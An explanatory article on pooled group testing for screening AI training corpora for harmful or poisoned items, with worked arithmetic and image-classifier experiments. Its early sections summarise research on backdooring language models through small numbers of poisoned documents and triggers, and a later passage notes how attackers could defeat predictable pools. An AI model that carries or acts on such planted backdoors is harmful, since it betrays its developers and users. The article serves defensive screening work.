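# Screening training data for harmful or poisoned examples with pooled classifier scores

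## What is being screened for, and what pooling means

Pooled screening searches a large collection for a few unwanted items. The screener tests items in groups, called pools, and closely inspects only the pools that look suspicious. In 1943 Robert Dorfman proposed using this method to screen American conscripts for syphilis, by mixing blood samples from many men and running one test on the mixture. A negative result would clear everyone in the pool, and a positive one would mean that at least one man had the disease. The problem has since grown into a branch of mathematics called group testing, which Aldridge, Johnson and Scarlett (2026) survey in their book *Group Testing*.

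Developers of AI models face a similar search. They train on millions of web pages, forum posts, question-and-answer pairs and images, and would want to remove only a tiny fraction of them. A person who spent one minute on each of a million items would need more than eight working years. An automatic classifier can score them all with little effort, but it makes mistakes, so somebody has to check what it flags. Pooling is one way to limit this manual checking. Aldridge and Ellis (2021), in *Pooled testing and its applications in the COVID-19 pandemic*, state that pooling is worthwhile only if the thing sought is rare enough and the test is accurate enough. The items developers want to remove are often easily rare enough, and the main doubt is whether the classifier is accurate enough.

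### Harmful examples and poisoned examples

A harmful example is a training item whose content is itself unwanted, such as abuse or instructions for building a weapon. The problem is in the text or image, so a careful reader can usually spot it from that item alone.

A poisoned example is a training item that somebody has planted to give the model a behaviour its developer does not want. The behaviour is often a backdoor, in which the model acts normally until a trigger, such as a particular phrase, appears in its input. An example is poisoned because of its effect on the model, which may not be apparent from reading the example.

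Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) describe an extreme case in *Homeopathic Learning*. They told a language model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to a user named Michael. They kept only lists of integers, so no example contained a German word. When they fine-tuned (trained further) a fresh copy of the same model on these lists alone, it never answered in German. But when they mixed the same lists with 100,000 that the model had written for other users without the German instruction, the resulting model answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it did not. A person reading one of the 5,000 lists would see nothing wrong with it. Whether the lists did any damage also depended on the rest of the dataset, which is a problem for any check that examines items one at a time. Some poison can be detected only by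 comparing many examples.

More familiar kinds of poison can also look like ordinary data. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, compared poison written as plain technical prose with poison written as conspicuous sample conversations. The plain prose worked better in most of their comparisons, and it has fewer signs for a filter to detect. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a smaller experiment, with 100 poisoned items among 5,040 clean ones, in which most of the filter settings tried found none of the poison.

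Where the difference between harmful and poisoned does not matter, "bad item" covers both.

### How little poison can be enough

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how many poisoned documents it takes to plant a simple backdoor. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Most models got the customary 20 or so tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, but some of the smaller ones got half or double that amount. The training sets therefore ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each set and repeated every combination with three random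 seeds.

The backdoor was a crude one that made the model produce gibberish after a trigger string and write normally otherwise. The team measured it by perplexity, which is high when the words of a text are improbable given the words before them. They counted an attack as successful if perplexity rose by at least 50 after the trigger. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. With 100 poisoned documents, the attack failed.

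The count of poisoned examples also mattered far more than their share in the team's other tests. One resumed the training of an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model with a backdoor that switched its output from English to German. Another fine-tuned a chat model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, and there an increase in clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. (The poisoned examples in that test were harmful ones as well, since each paired a harmful request with a compliant answer.)

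The figure of 250 may not apply to every model or behaviour. Gibberish and language switching are easy to teach. In its summary of the study, Anthropic left open whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more complex behaviours, such as writing vulnerable code, which earlier researchers had found harder to plant. Continued training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. In an appendix, the team reports that the pretraining backdoors did not survive post-training, the later stages that turn a raw text predictor into an assistant, but they checked this only with fairly small models and a simple form of fine-tuning.

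No one seems to have corrected the result or independently rerun the experiment. Later work narrows its scope. Hu and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, tested a much more demanding behaviour, in which an AI agent runs an attacker's command after full post-training. In their runs, 250 documents produced no successes at 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion parameters. With 2,500 documents, a 4-billion-parameter model ran the command in at least one of 32 attempts on 1.4% of prompts. That figure is very noisy, since it comes from a single training run and a run with 50,000 documents scored lower, at 0.8%.

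For fine-tuning, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, again found that success depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share, but no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, planted a preference for one named entity over another and found that less than 15% of the effect remained after fine-tuning in their two largest models. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, relate the poisoned share of a corpus to a general loss of quality. They do not measure whether backdoors succeed, so their work does not test the 250-document result.

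For someone designing a screen, the exact number matters less than the fact that it stays roughly fixed as corpora grow. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for a 13-billion-parameter one. If we assume an average of 1,000 tokens per document, the larger corpus holds 260 million documents, of which about one in a million is poisoned. Real corpora can contain poison at about this scale. *Apertus* (2025), which presents an open language model, describes planting 50 short conversations, each included twice, in the model's pretraining data to study the effect.

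If an attack needs a fixed number of poisoned documents, the share a screen must catch depends on how many the attacker plants. Removing 150 of 250 documents of the gibberish type would leave 100, which were too few for the attack to work in the experiment, so catching 60% might be enough. An attacker who expects a screen can plant 2,500, and the screen would then have to catch 96% to leave 100. Hu and colleagues conclude that filters need to catch nearly everything, which seems right against an attacker who can easily add documents.

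The frequency of harmful examples depends on where the data came from. A scrape of an abusive forum may be full of them, so a screener has to estimate the frequency for each dataset.

### Prevalence, sensitivity and the false positive rate

Prevalence is the share of items in the dataset that are bad. Sensitivity, which some papers call recall, is the share of bad items that a test flags. The false positive rate is the share of clean items that the test flags.

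Suppose a dataset has 1,000,000 items, 1,000 of them bad, and a classifier has a sensitivity of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%. Checking every item gives these counts:

| | Bad items | Clean items | All items |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 950 | 9,990 | 10,940 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 989,010 | 989,060 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

The classifier sounds accurate, and yet fewer than one flag in eleven points to a bad item. The clean items outnumber the bad ones by 999 to 1, so a small error rate among them swamps a high success rate among the others. Writing *p* for prevalence, *s* for sensitivity and *f* for the false positive rate, the share of flags that are correct is

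*s p* / (*s p* + *f* (1 − *p*)),

which comes to 8.7% here. To make half the flags correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.095%, roughly a tenth of what it is. Raising the sensitivity to a perfect 100% would barely help: the share of correct flags would go from 8.7% to 9.1%.

The ratio of false to true flags is much worse at the prevalence in the 13-billion-parameter experiment. If the same classifier screened 260 million documents, 250 of them poisoned, it would flag about 238 of the poisoned documents and 2.6 million clean ones. A reviewer would have to check about 11,000 flagged documents for each poisoned one found. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the classifier detects poisoned documents as well as it detects openly harmful ones.

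The same terms apply to pools, with different values. A pool is bad if it contains at least one bad item, and clean otherwise. A pooled test's sensitivity is the share of bad pools it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of clean pools it flags. If the screener divides the million items at random into 50,000 pools of 20, about 990 pools will be bad, so prevalence is about 2% among pools, against 0.1% among items. The screener therefore can't assume that a sensitivity or error rate measured on single items applies to pools.

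### Three procedures that go by the name of pooling

People use "pooling" for procedures that do different jobs, and it is easy to take evidence about one of them for evidence about another.

In a merged pool, the classifier receives several items combined and returns one score for all of them. A screener might join 20 forum posts into a single passage, run the classifier once and get a score of 0.7. This is the form of pooling closest to Dorfman's mixed blood samples. The score indicates whether the pool contains at least one bad item, but not which one. To find it, the screener needs a retest, which is a second test of the members of a flagged pool, usually one by one. The method saves work only if most pools never need a retest. Ghosh, Saxena and Rajwade (2023), in *Efficient Neural Network based Classification and Outlier Detection for Image Moderation*, distinguish this yes-or-no test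 from a quantitative one, which returns the number of bad items in the pool. Dilution can affect both tests. One abusive sentence among nineteen harmless posts may change the score too little to notice, just as too much healthy blood can hide an infected sample.

A prompt batch also gives a model several items at once, but the model labels each one separately. The screener numbers the 20 posts, puts them in one prompt to a language model with the definition of abuse, and gets back 20 labels, such as "abusive" for post 14. Since every post gets its own label, the screener doesn't have to retest a pool to find the bad ones. Batching saves work because the prompt gives the instructions once instead of 20 times. However, the other posts in the prompt, or a post's place in the list, may affect its label.

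The third procedure, the flag count, starts after a classifier has scored every item separately. It counts the flagged items in a pool to test whether there are more than the classifier's false positives would explain. Suppose a classifier with a 1% false positive rate flags three of 20 posts from one account. If its errors are independent, only about one in 1,000 clean pools of this size would have three or more flags, so the account is worth inspecting. A flag count saves no classifier runs, though it can reduce the inspection that follows. It is also poor at finding a lone bad item, because about 18% of clean pools of 20 would contain at least one flag.

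### Where the evidence comes from

Nobody appears to have published an end-to-end test of group testing on a language model's training corpus, in which researchers pool the items, retest the flagged pools and count the bad items that were missed. Aldridge and colleagues list many uses of group testing in machine learning, including detecting objects in pooled images, finding outliers and identifying malicious participants when many computers train a model together. Their list, which they say is not exhaustive, does not include screening a training corpus.

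The evidence therefore comes from neighbouring fields. For merged pools, it comes mostly from work on images. According to Aldridge and colleagues, Liang and Zou averaged the pixels or internal features of several pictures and found pools of at least 16 workable. For prompt batches, the evidence comes from text annotation, where researchers use language models to label texts. The reasoning behind flag counts is mainly statistical, with some support from research on data poisoning. Souly and colleagues and Hu and colleagues trained models on poisoned corpora to measure attacks, but did not test a pooled screen.

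Some results apply across these settings better than others. The arithmetic of false positives is the same for blood, images and text. But a pool size that works for images is a much weaker guide to what will work for text, because a screener can average the pixels of two images but has no equally direct way to average the words of two documents.

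## Choosing the pool size and the retesting schedule

The best pool size depends mainly on how rare the bad items are. It is easiest to calculate for a perfect test, which flags every pool that contains a bad item and no others. No classifier is perfect, so a real screen would save fewer tests than the calculations below suggest. The calculations also count all tests equally, although testing a large pool may take more compute than testing a single item.

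### Dorfman's two rounds

In Dorfman's procedure, the screener divides the items into pools of equal size, tests each pool once, and then tests each item in the flagged pools individually.

Let *g* be the number of items in a pool and *p* the prevalence, and suppose that each item is bad or clean independently of the others. All *g* members are clean with probability (1 − *p*)ᵍ, so the test flags the pool with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵍ. Each flag leads to *g* retests. Including the first test, a pool therefore needs on average

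1 + *g* (1 − (1 − *p*)ᵍ)

tests. Dividing by *g* gives the average number of tests per item:

1/*g* + 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵍ.

The term 1/*g* shrinks as the pools grow, because each first-round test covers more items. The rest of the formula is the share of items that need a retest, which rises with *g*. When bad items are rare, that share is close to *gp*, so the total is roughly 1/*g* + *gp*. This total is smallest when *g* = 1/√*p*, and screening then takes about 2√*p* tests per item.

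For a million items with a prevalence of 0.1%, the screener makes 31,250 pools of 32, since 1/√0.001 is about 32. The test flags about 985 of these pools, and retesting their members takes about 31,500 more tests. The total is about 62,800 tests, or 0.063 per item, about a sixteenth as many as testing every item individually. The exact pool size hardly matters, since any size from 20 to 50 keeps the total below 0.07 tests per item.

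A wrong estimate of the prevalence wastes more tests. If 1% of the items are bad, pools of 32 need 0.31 tests per item, while pools of 11 need only 0.20. A small pilot can prevent this. When bad items are rare, the prevalence is roughly the share of random pools that the test flags, divided by the pool size. If the test flags 32 out of 1,000 random pools of 32, the prevalence is about 0.1%.

At a prevalence of 10%, which a scrape of an abusive forum might reach, the approximation gives a pool size of three. Under the exact formula, pools of four are slightly better, at 0.59 tests per item. That still saves about 40% of the tests, but a third of the pools are now flagged.

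Dorfman's procedure saves no tests when the prevalence is above about 31%. For prevalence *p* and pool size *g*, it beats individual testing only if (1 − *p*)ᵍ is greater than 1/*g*. Pools of three meet this condition up to a prevalence of 30.7%, higher than any other pool size. At 35%, they would need 1.06 tests per item. More sophisticated schemes extend the range only a little, because individual testing is the best possible method once the prevalence reaches about 38%, if the items are independent, according to Aldridge and colleagues.

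At the other extreme, where poisoned documents are very rare, dilution is likely to limit a real classifier to pools much smaller than the formula gives. For the 260 million documents with 250 poisoned ones from the previous section, the formula gives pools of about 1,000 and some 510,000 tests instead of 260 million. But each test would have to detect one poisoned document among a thousand.

### Splitting flagged pools

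When the prevalence is 0.1%, most flagged pools of 32 contain only one bad item, so retesting all 32 members is wasteful. Aldridge and colleagues describe an early improvement by Sterrett. The screener tests the members one at a time until it finds a bad one, then tests the rest together. With one bad item in a random position, this takes between 17 and 18 retests on average.

Repeated splitting, also called binary splitting, is faster. Suppose the test has flagged a pool of posts numbered 1 to 32, and only post 14 is bad. The screener proceeds as follows:

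1. Test posts 1–16 together. The test flags them, so at least one is bad.
2. Test posts 1–8. They are clean, so there is a bad post among 9–16.
3. Test posts 9–12. They are clean, so there is a bad post among 13–16.
4. Test posts 13–14. The test flags them.
5. Test post 13. It is clean, so post 14 must be bad and needs no test of its own.

Posts 15 to 32 are still unresolved, because the flag on posts 1 to 16 gives no information about the others. One more pooled test clears them. This brings the total for the 32 posts to seven tests, including the one on the full pool, compared with 33 under Dorfman's procedure.

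Since a flag now leads to only a handful of retests, the screener can tolerate more flags and start with larger pools. Aldridge and colleagues analyse a version in which the unresolved items go back into the untested collection. If the starting size has to be a power of two, their formula gives a best pool size of 512 at a prevalence of 0.1%, and screening the million items takes about 11,500 tests.

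The drawback is that finding one bad item can take ten tests in a row, each depending on the result of the one before. Laboratories that tested for Covid-19 mostly chose Dorfman's procedure, which needs only two rounds, partly because their tests were slow. The delay matters less with an automatic classifier that returns a score in a second.

### Overlapping pools in a single round

The screener can avoid waiting altogether by fixing all the pools in advance and putting each item into several of them. A pooling matrix records these assignments, with a row for each pool, a column for each item, and a 1 wherever the pool contains the item. The matrix below places each of 12 items, A to L, in three of nine pools, and no two items share more than one pool. The last column gives the test results if E is the only bad item.

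| Pool | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J | K | L | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | | | 1 | | | 1 | | | 1 | | | clean |
| 2 | 1 | | | | 1 | | | 1 | | | 1 | | flagged |
| 3 | 1 | | | | | 1 | | | 1 | | | 1 | clean |
| 4 | | 1 | | 1 | | | | | 1 | | 1 | | clean |
| 5 | | 1 | | | 1 | | 1 | | | | | 1 | flagged |
| 6 | | 1 | | | | 1 | | 1 | | 1 | | | clean |
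| 7 | | | 1 | 1 | | | | 1 | | | | 1 | clean |
| 8 | | | 1 | | 1 | | | | 1 | 1 | | | flagged |
| 9 | | | 1 | | | 1 | 1 | | | | 1 | | clean |

The simplest way to decode the results is to clear every member of a clean pool and treat all other items as bad. Pool 1 clears A, D, G and J, pool 3 clears F, I and L, and pool 4 clears B and K. Pool 6 clears H and pool 7 clears C, which leaves only E to be treated as bad.

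With a perfect test, this rule never clears a bad item, but it can leave clean items uncleared. In this matrix, it clears every clean item when any two items are bad, because a clean item shares at most one pool with each bad item and so has at least one clean pool among its three. It can fail with three bad items. If D, E and F are all bad, the test flags all nine pools and the rule clears nothing. Even when some clean items remain uncleared, the screener can sometimes confirm a bad one, because if a flagged pool has only one uncleared member, that member must be bad.

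The rule can also fail when the test makes mistakes. If the test misses E in pool 5, the rule wrongly clears E. An error-tolerant version treats an item as bad if enough of its pools are flagged, for example two out of three. E is still in two flagged pools, 2 and 8, while every other item is in at most one, so the screener again identifies only E. However, if E and G are both bad and the test makes no mistakes, the two-out-of-three rule also picks out the clean items A, C, J and K. Placing each item in more pools makes it easier to separate bad items from clean ones that happen to be in flagged pools. Aldridge and colleagues set the required share of flagged pools from the test's error rate, so the screener must know that rate.

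Using nine tests for 12 items saves little, but pooling saves a larger share of the tests in large collections. For a million items with 1,000 bad ones, the screener could test some 37,600 pools, each with about 1,000 randomly chosen items. The simple rule would then leave about one clean item still suspected, on average.

A second round reduces the number of tests further. The screener can arrange 10,000 items in a grid of 100 rows and 100 columns, test each row and each column as a pool, and retest only the items whose row and column are both flagged. At a prevalence of 0.1%, this takes about 0.030 tests per item, less than half as many as Dorfman's procedure. Putting each item into nine random pools of 700 and then doing individual retests lowers the number to 0.016.

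### The lower limit on the number of tests

A counting argument shows how far such improvements can go. A series of *T* yes-or-no tests can produce at most 2ᵀ different patterns of results. If *k* of *n* items are bad, each possible set of *k* items must lead to a different pattern, or the screener cannot tell which set is the right one. *T* must therefore be at least the base-2 logarithm of the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. When *k* is large but still a small part of *n*, this is roughly

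*k* log₂(*n*/*k*) + 1.44 *k*,

or about 11,400 tests for 1,000 bad items in a million. Randomness cannot get around the limit. Aldridge and colleagues show that each test short of it halves the best possible chance of identifying the whole set, so a scheme that is ten tests short succeeds at most once in about 1,000 attempts.

The table compares the schemes for the same million items. Its last column gives the average number of tests that include each item.

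| Scheme | Pool size | Rounds | Tests | Times covered |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Every item individually | 1 | 1 | 1,000,000 | 1 |
| Dorfman | 32 | 2 | 62,800 | 1.03 |
| Random overlapping pools, no retests | about 1,000 | 1 | 37,600 | 37.6 |
| Grid of rows and columns, then retests | 100 | 2 | 29,900 | 2.01 |
| Nine pools per item, then retests | 700 | 2 | 15,900 | 9.00 |
| Repeated splitting | 512 at first | many | 11,500 | 1.8 |
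| Lower limit | any | any | 11,400 | – |

Repeated splitting comes within 1% of the limit, while Dorfman's procedure needs more than five times as many tests. This is because a yes-or-no test provides the most information, one bit, when a flag is about as likely as a clean result. At this prevalence, a pool of 32 is flagged only 3% of the time and yields about a fifth of a bit, while a pool of 512 is flagged 40% of the time.

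Even the best single-round scheme cannot always reach the limit. Under Aldridge and colleagues' formula for very large collections, a single round needs about 44% more tests than the limit when the number of bad items is the square root of the total, as it is here.

The last column matters for text. If a classifier has to read every word of a pool, and the computing it needs depends on the number of words, none of the pooled schemes uses less computing than testing every item once. Overlapping pools with no retests would make it read the entire collection more than 37 times. Pooling saves computing only if testing a pool takes much less of it than testing each member separately, for example when the screener averages several images into one.

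### Tests that return a count

A quantitative test, which counts the bad items in a pool, gives the screener more information than a flag. In the splitting example, the test on the full pool would return a count of one. Once the screener has found post 14, the other posts must all be clean, so the final test on posts 15 to 32 is unnecessary.

Counts also help with overlapping pools. When D, E and F are bad in the 12-item matrix, each of the nine pools contains exactly one bad item. The counts add up to nine, and since every item is in three pools, there must be three bad items. Only four sets of three fit the results: A, B and C; D, E and F; G, H and I; or J, K and L. Two more yes-or-no tests identify the bad set. The screener tests A and D together, then A alone if the test flags them or G alone if it doesn't.

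Using counts can in theory greatly reduce the number of tests, because a count can carry much more than one bit. For very large collections, Aldridge and colleagues put the minimum for a single round at about 2*k* log(*n*/*k*) / log *k* tests. That is about 2,000 tests for 1,000 bad items in a million, less than a fifth of the limit for yes-or-no tests. Efficient methods for decoding the counts are harder to find, and the existing ones sometimes need more tests than this minimum.

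In *Verifiable Deep Quantitative Group Testing*, Grampurohit, Mulleti and Rajwade (2025) use a standard random design in which each pool holds about half of all the items. In simulations with 100 items, six of them bad on average, a small neural network identified the bad items from the count in each pool about as well as an established algorithm that was given the true number of bad items. The researchers calculated these counts and added occasional errors of one, rather than getting them from a classifier. With a million items, the same design would need a test that could count, say, 497 bad items in a pool of 500,000.

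### Which items to put together

All these calculations assume that bad items occur independently of one another. In practice they may come in clusters, for instance because one account wrote many abusive posts. Putting such items in the same pool can then save more tests than pooling at random.

Suppose the 1,000 bad items in the million came from 125 accounts, eight from each. If the screener shuffles everything into pools of 32, the test flags about 985 pools, as before. If the screener instead keeps each account's posts in one pool, and no two of the 125 accounts share a pool, the test flags only 125 pools. Retests fall from 31,500 to 4,000, and the total number of tests falls from 62,800 to about 35,250.

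Grouping by source carries little risk in Dorfman's procedure with a perfect test. The worst arrangement, with every bad item in a different pool, requires 63,250 tests, less than 1% more than random pools. An attacker who spreads poison across many sources can therefore remove the benefit of grouping but can't add many tests. The pilot for estimating prevalence should still use random pools, since clustering bad items causes fewer pools to be flagged and would make the estimate too low.

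The measured gains come from Covid-19 testing and are smaller than in this example. Landolfi and Lall (2023), in *Optimal Dorfman Group Testing for Symmetric Distributions*, analysed 112,800 samples that a team at the Hebrew University had tested in pools of eight. About 1.6% were positive. The team's technicians had often put family members and roommates in the same pool. If infections had been independent, Dorfman's procedure would have screened 4.04 people per test. When Landolfi and Lall shuffled the samples within batches of 80, the figure was 4.38, because people in the same batch often came from the same place. With the pools as the technicians had arranged them, it was 4.71, which amounts to 14% fewer tests than under independence. (The data did not record the batches, so Landolfi and Lall reconstructed them from the times of the tests.)

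Clustering also changes the best pool size. The formula for the expected number of tests still works if the screener replaces (1 − *p*)ᵍ with the actual probability that a pool of *g* items is clean, which is higher when bad items cluster. In the Covid data, this raised the recommended size from eight to ten. The gain was slight, from 4.38 to 4.48 people per test with shuffled samples, and Landolfi and Lall measured it on the same data they had used to choose the size.

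If whole sources are bad, the screener can treat each source as a single item. Aldridge and colleagues describe a scheme by Nikolopoulos and colleagues that finds the infected communities by repeated splitting and then tests all their members individually. If there were 10,000 accounts with 100 posts each, and 20 of the accounts had 50 bad posts each, the scheme would find all 1,000 bad posts in about 2,200 tests. This is far below the limit of 11,400 because that limit assumes that any 1,000 items are equally likely to be the bad ones. However, the first pools would contain 500 accounts and 50,000 posts, which would again make bad posts hard to detect. If each bad account had only one or two bad posts, the screener would need fewer tests if it pooled the account's posts again instead of testing them all individually.

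Sources do not always have clear boundaries. Li, Chai and Zhang (2026), in *Graph-Aware Group Testing with Locally Clustered Infections*, assume only that the tester knows who has been in contact with whom. Assigning people to overlapping pools at random scatters a cluster of infected people across many pools, which leaves few clean pools to clear everyone else. To avoid this, they choose one representative for each pool and space the representatives widely across the contact network. People closer to a representative are more likely to join that pool, and a setting controls how much closeness matters. The average pool size stays the same as in a random design.

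Li and colleagues prove that under certain conditions their pools clear more uninfected people than random pools do, and report better results in simulations on artificial and real networks. For training data, shared accounts, web domains or near-identical passages might replace contacts, but this is a guess because the study deals only with infections.

When the pools overlap and there are no retests, random assignment, unlike grouping, has a low error rate for any set of bad items, as long as nobody chose the set with knowledge of the pools. An attacker who could predict the pools might arrange the poison so that many clean items could not be cleared, as happens to D, E and F in the small matrix. By a bound that Aldridge and colleagues quote, a single-round design would need at least 866,000 pools before the simple rule was certain to work for every possible set of 1,000 bad items in a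 million. Drawing the pools at random after collecting the data, and keeping them secret, guards against such an attacker with far fewer pools.

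## Merging several items into one pass of a classifier

Researchers have found ways to test a pool of images with much less computation than testing each image separately, by changing where a neural network combines its inputs. The network processes an image in layers. The early layers turn the pixels into features, which are numbers that reflect edges, textures and simple shapes, and the later layers turn the features into a score. If the images are combined before some or all of these layers, those layers run only once for the whole pool.

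*Neural Group Testing to Accelerate Deep Learning* (Liang and Zou, 2020) compared three ways of merging images, using the search for rare pictures of firearms as an example.

### Where the images merge

The simplest way to merge items is to average their raw inputs. For two photographs, the screener averages each pixel of one with the same pixel of the other, and the result looks like a double exposure. The network stays the same, and classifying a pool of any size takes as much computation as classifying a single image. Liang and Zou took the idea from Mixup, a training method that averages, say, a cat picture and a dog picture and labels the result half cat and half dog. The weakness is that averaging fades each image, so a gun in a pool of four keeps only a quarter of its contrast.

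The second way is to merge features. Each image goes through the early layers separately, the screener combines the results, and the later layers run once for the whole pool. Liang and Zou combined the results by taking the highest value of each feature across the pool. Suppose a feature that responds to gun barrels has a value of 9 for one image and 1 for each of the other seven. The average would be 2, but the maximum is still 9, so the seven harmless images don't weaken the signal from the gun. The order of the images in the pool also doesn't affect the maximum.

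Let *e* be the share of the network's computing that the early layers take, and *g* the pool size. Each image needs the early layers in full and a *g*th part of the later ones, so the first round costs

*e* + (1 − *e*)/*g*

per image, where 1 is the cost of testing one image individually. In Liang and Zou's network, *e* was about 22%, judging by the computing totals they report. Pools of eight then cost 0.22 + 0.78/8, or about 32% of individual testing. However large the pools, the cost can't fall below 22%. Even with a perfect test and a prevalence of 0.1%, Dorfman's procedure would need at least 28% of the computing of individual testing, with pools of about 28. The figure of 6% in the previous section holds only if a pooled test costs the same as an individual one.

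The third way is to merge in a tree. Eight images become four pairs after the first few layers, then two groups of four some layers later, and finally one group of eight. Because merging starts earlier, the first round takes less compute, about 25% of what individual testing takes for pools of eight.

### Training the network on pools

A network trained to classify single images needs further training before it can classify pools. Liang and Zou started from the parameters of the single-image classifier, added no new ones, and fine-tuned the network for a few rounds. In each round, they drew equal numbers of bad and clean pools at random from a labelled collection. Each pool's label indicated only whether it contained at least one firearm.

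Anyone with labelled items can make such pools without further labelling, but they need examples of the kind of bad item the screen is meant to find. At a prevalence of 0.1%, fewer than 1 in 100 pools of eight items contain a bad one, so a network trained on equal numbers of bad and clean pools will probably flag too many pools.

### The firearm test

Liang and Zou ran the test on 48,800 images from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and about 50 of the images showed firearms. They left out ambiguous categories such as holsters and military uniforms, which made the task easier than real moderation. Their classifier was ResNeXt-101, an image network from 2017.

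The table gives the results for Dorfman's two rounds. The figures for clean pools are calculated from the number of retests, and the last column compares the total compute with that used by individual testing.

| Merging | Pool size | Sensitivity | Retests | Clean pools flagged | Computing |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 1 | 100% | – | – | 100% |
| Pixels | 2 | 92% | 2,994 | 6% | 56.1% |
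| Pixels | 4 | 64% | 6,664 | 13% | 38.7% |
| Features | 2 | 100% | 234 | 0.3% | 61.6% |
| Features | 4 | 100% | 780 | 1% | 43.2% |
| Features | 8 | 100% | 2,256 | 4% | 36.5% |
| Features | 16 | 100% | 6,288 | 11% | 39.9% |
| Tree | 4 | 100% | 708 | 1% | 36.4% |
| Tree | 8 | 100% | 3,208 | 6% | 31.8% |
| Tree | 16 | 100% | 12,576 | 25% | 46.1% |

Averaging pixels failed even with small pools. It missed about four of the 50 firearms in pools of two and 18 in pools of four. The individual classifier found all 50, so the merging must have caused these losses. Averaging pixels also caused many more false flags than the other methods at the same pool sizes.

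The test counts imply that the network flagged 3.8% of clean pools when features were merged in pools of eight, and 11% with pools of 16. For pools of eight, the first round took 6,100 tests and the whole procedure took 8,356, so there were 2,256 retests. Each flagged pool leads to eight retests, so the network flagged 282 pools. About 50 of these contained a firearm, and the other 232 were among some 6,050 clean pools. The same calculation for pools of 16 gives 343 out of 3,000.

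These false flags make pools of 16 take more compute than pools of eight. The larger pools reduce the compute for the first round from 31.9% to 27.0% of that for individual testing, a saving of 4.9 percentage points. But the network flags 12.9% of all pools instead of 4.6%, and every member of a flagged pool needs a full individual test, so the retests add 8.3 percentage points.

Larger pools produce more false flags partly because they contain more clean images that might look like a firearm. But if each clean image independently had the same chance of causing a false flag, the 3.8% rate for pools of eight would imply about 7.5% for pools of 16, and the actual rate was 11%. One possible reason for the difference is that the highest values of different features can come from different images, and the combination may resemble a gun even though no single image does.

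Liang and Zou also reduced retesting by adding rounds, splitting each flagged pool into smaller ones and testing these before any single images. They could reuse the stored features from the first round for the smaller pools. With tree merging and pools of 16, this reduced the retests from 12,576 to 3,676 and the computing from 46.1% to 26.43% of that needed for individual testing, the lowest figure in the study. They also tried a single round in which each image was in two pools of four. It found all the firearms but took 61% of the computing of individual testing.

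Pooling also reduced the number of clean images flagged. Individual testing flagged 0.18% of them, or about 88 images. Two rounds with features merged in pools of eight flagged 0.04%, or about 20, because a clean image was now flagged only if both tests were positive. The errors of the two tests were not independent, however. The individual classifier flagged almost 1% of the roughly 2,200 clean images that were retested, about five times its usual rate, evidently because images misclassified as firearms in one test tend to be misclassified in the other.

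The 100% sensitivity is quite uncertain because it was measured on only 50 pictures of firearms. A test that catches 95% of firearms would still find all 50 in about 8% of such experiments. At the 95% confidence level, finding 50 out of 50 rules out only sensitivities below about 94%. The table lists seven configurations with merging and perfect scores, but together they add little evidence because they were all tested on the same 50 pictures.

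### Counting the bad images in a pool

Three years later, Ghosh, Saxena and Rajwade ran a larger test in *Efficient Neural Network based Classification and Outlier Detection for Image Moderation*. They kept the feature merging and the ResNeXt-101 network but changed the last layer to have nine outputs for a pool of eight images, one for each possible number of bad images from zero to eight. They trained it on pools with known numbers of bad images. Of these pools, 40% were clean, 24% had one bad image and the rest had more. On separate validation pools, the network usually estimated the number of bad images to within one, and it wrongly reported a bad image in about 2% of clean pools.

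Ghosh and colleagues combined these counts with overlapping pools. They put each batch of 100 images into 50 pools of eight, with every image in four pools. Liang and Zou's design reran the early layers on an image for every pool it joined, which made more than two pools per image impractical. Ghosh and colleagues ran the early layers once per image and reused the features, so a batch needs 100 runs of the early layers and 50 of the later ones. By the formula above, that is 0.22 + 0.78/2, or 61% of the computation for individual testing, which matches the figure they report.

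To identify the bad images, they used two decoding methods that look for a small set of images consistent with all 50 counts, allowing for some errors. They compared these with individual testing, with Dorfman's procedure for pools of eight, and with simpler rules based on yes-or-no results.

For the firearm task, they mixed 931 test pictures of guns, most or all of them from films, with 48,800 other images. From these they drew nine sets of a million images each, with gun prevalences from 0.1% to 10%. A second task used sets of 100,000 security-camera images, some showing knives. Pictures recur many times in these sets, so a million images are not a million independent trials. But each gun appears in many different pools, and there are far more guns than Liang and Zou's 50.

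This test gives good reason to doubt the perfect sensitivity reported in the earlier test. Dorfman's procedure with merged features, which had found all 50 firearms, had much lower sensitivity here than the two decoders that used counts. It misses every bad image in a pool that the network wrongly clears. Such errors were more common at low prevalence, because most bad pools then contain only one bad image, which the network sometimes misses. The two decoders use counts from four pools per image, so the other three pools can make up for an error in one. Their accuracy was close to that of individual testing.

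Tree merging also failed in early experiments by Ghosh and colleagues, who dropped it because its accuracy on the film pictures was poor. The 26.43% figure therefore comes from a design that the only follow-up study on firearms could not use.

At high prevalence, the counts helped in a different way, by keeping the decoder from flagging clean images. All four of a clean image's pools can then easily contain bad images, and a decoder with only yes-or-no results flags the clean one too. If a pool's count is only two, the decoder can usually clear the other six images.

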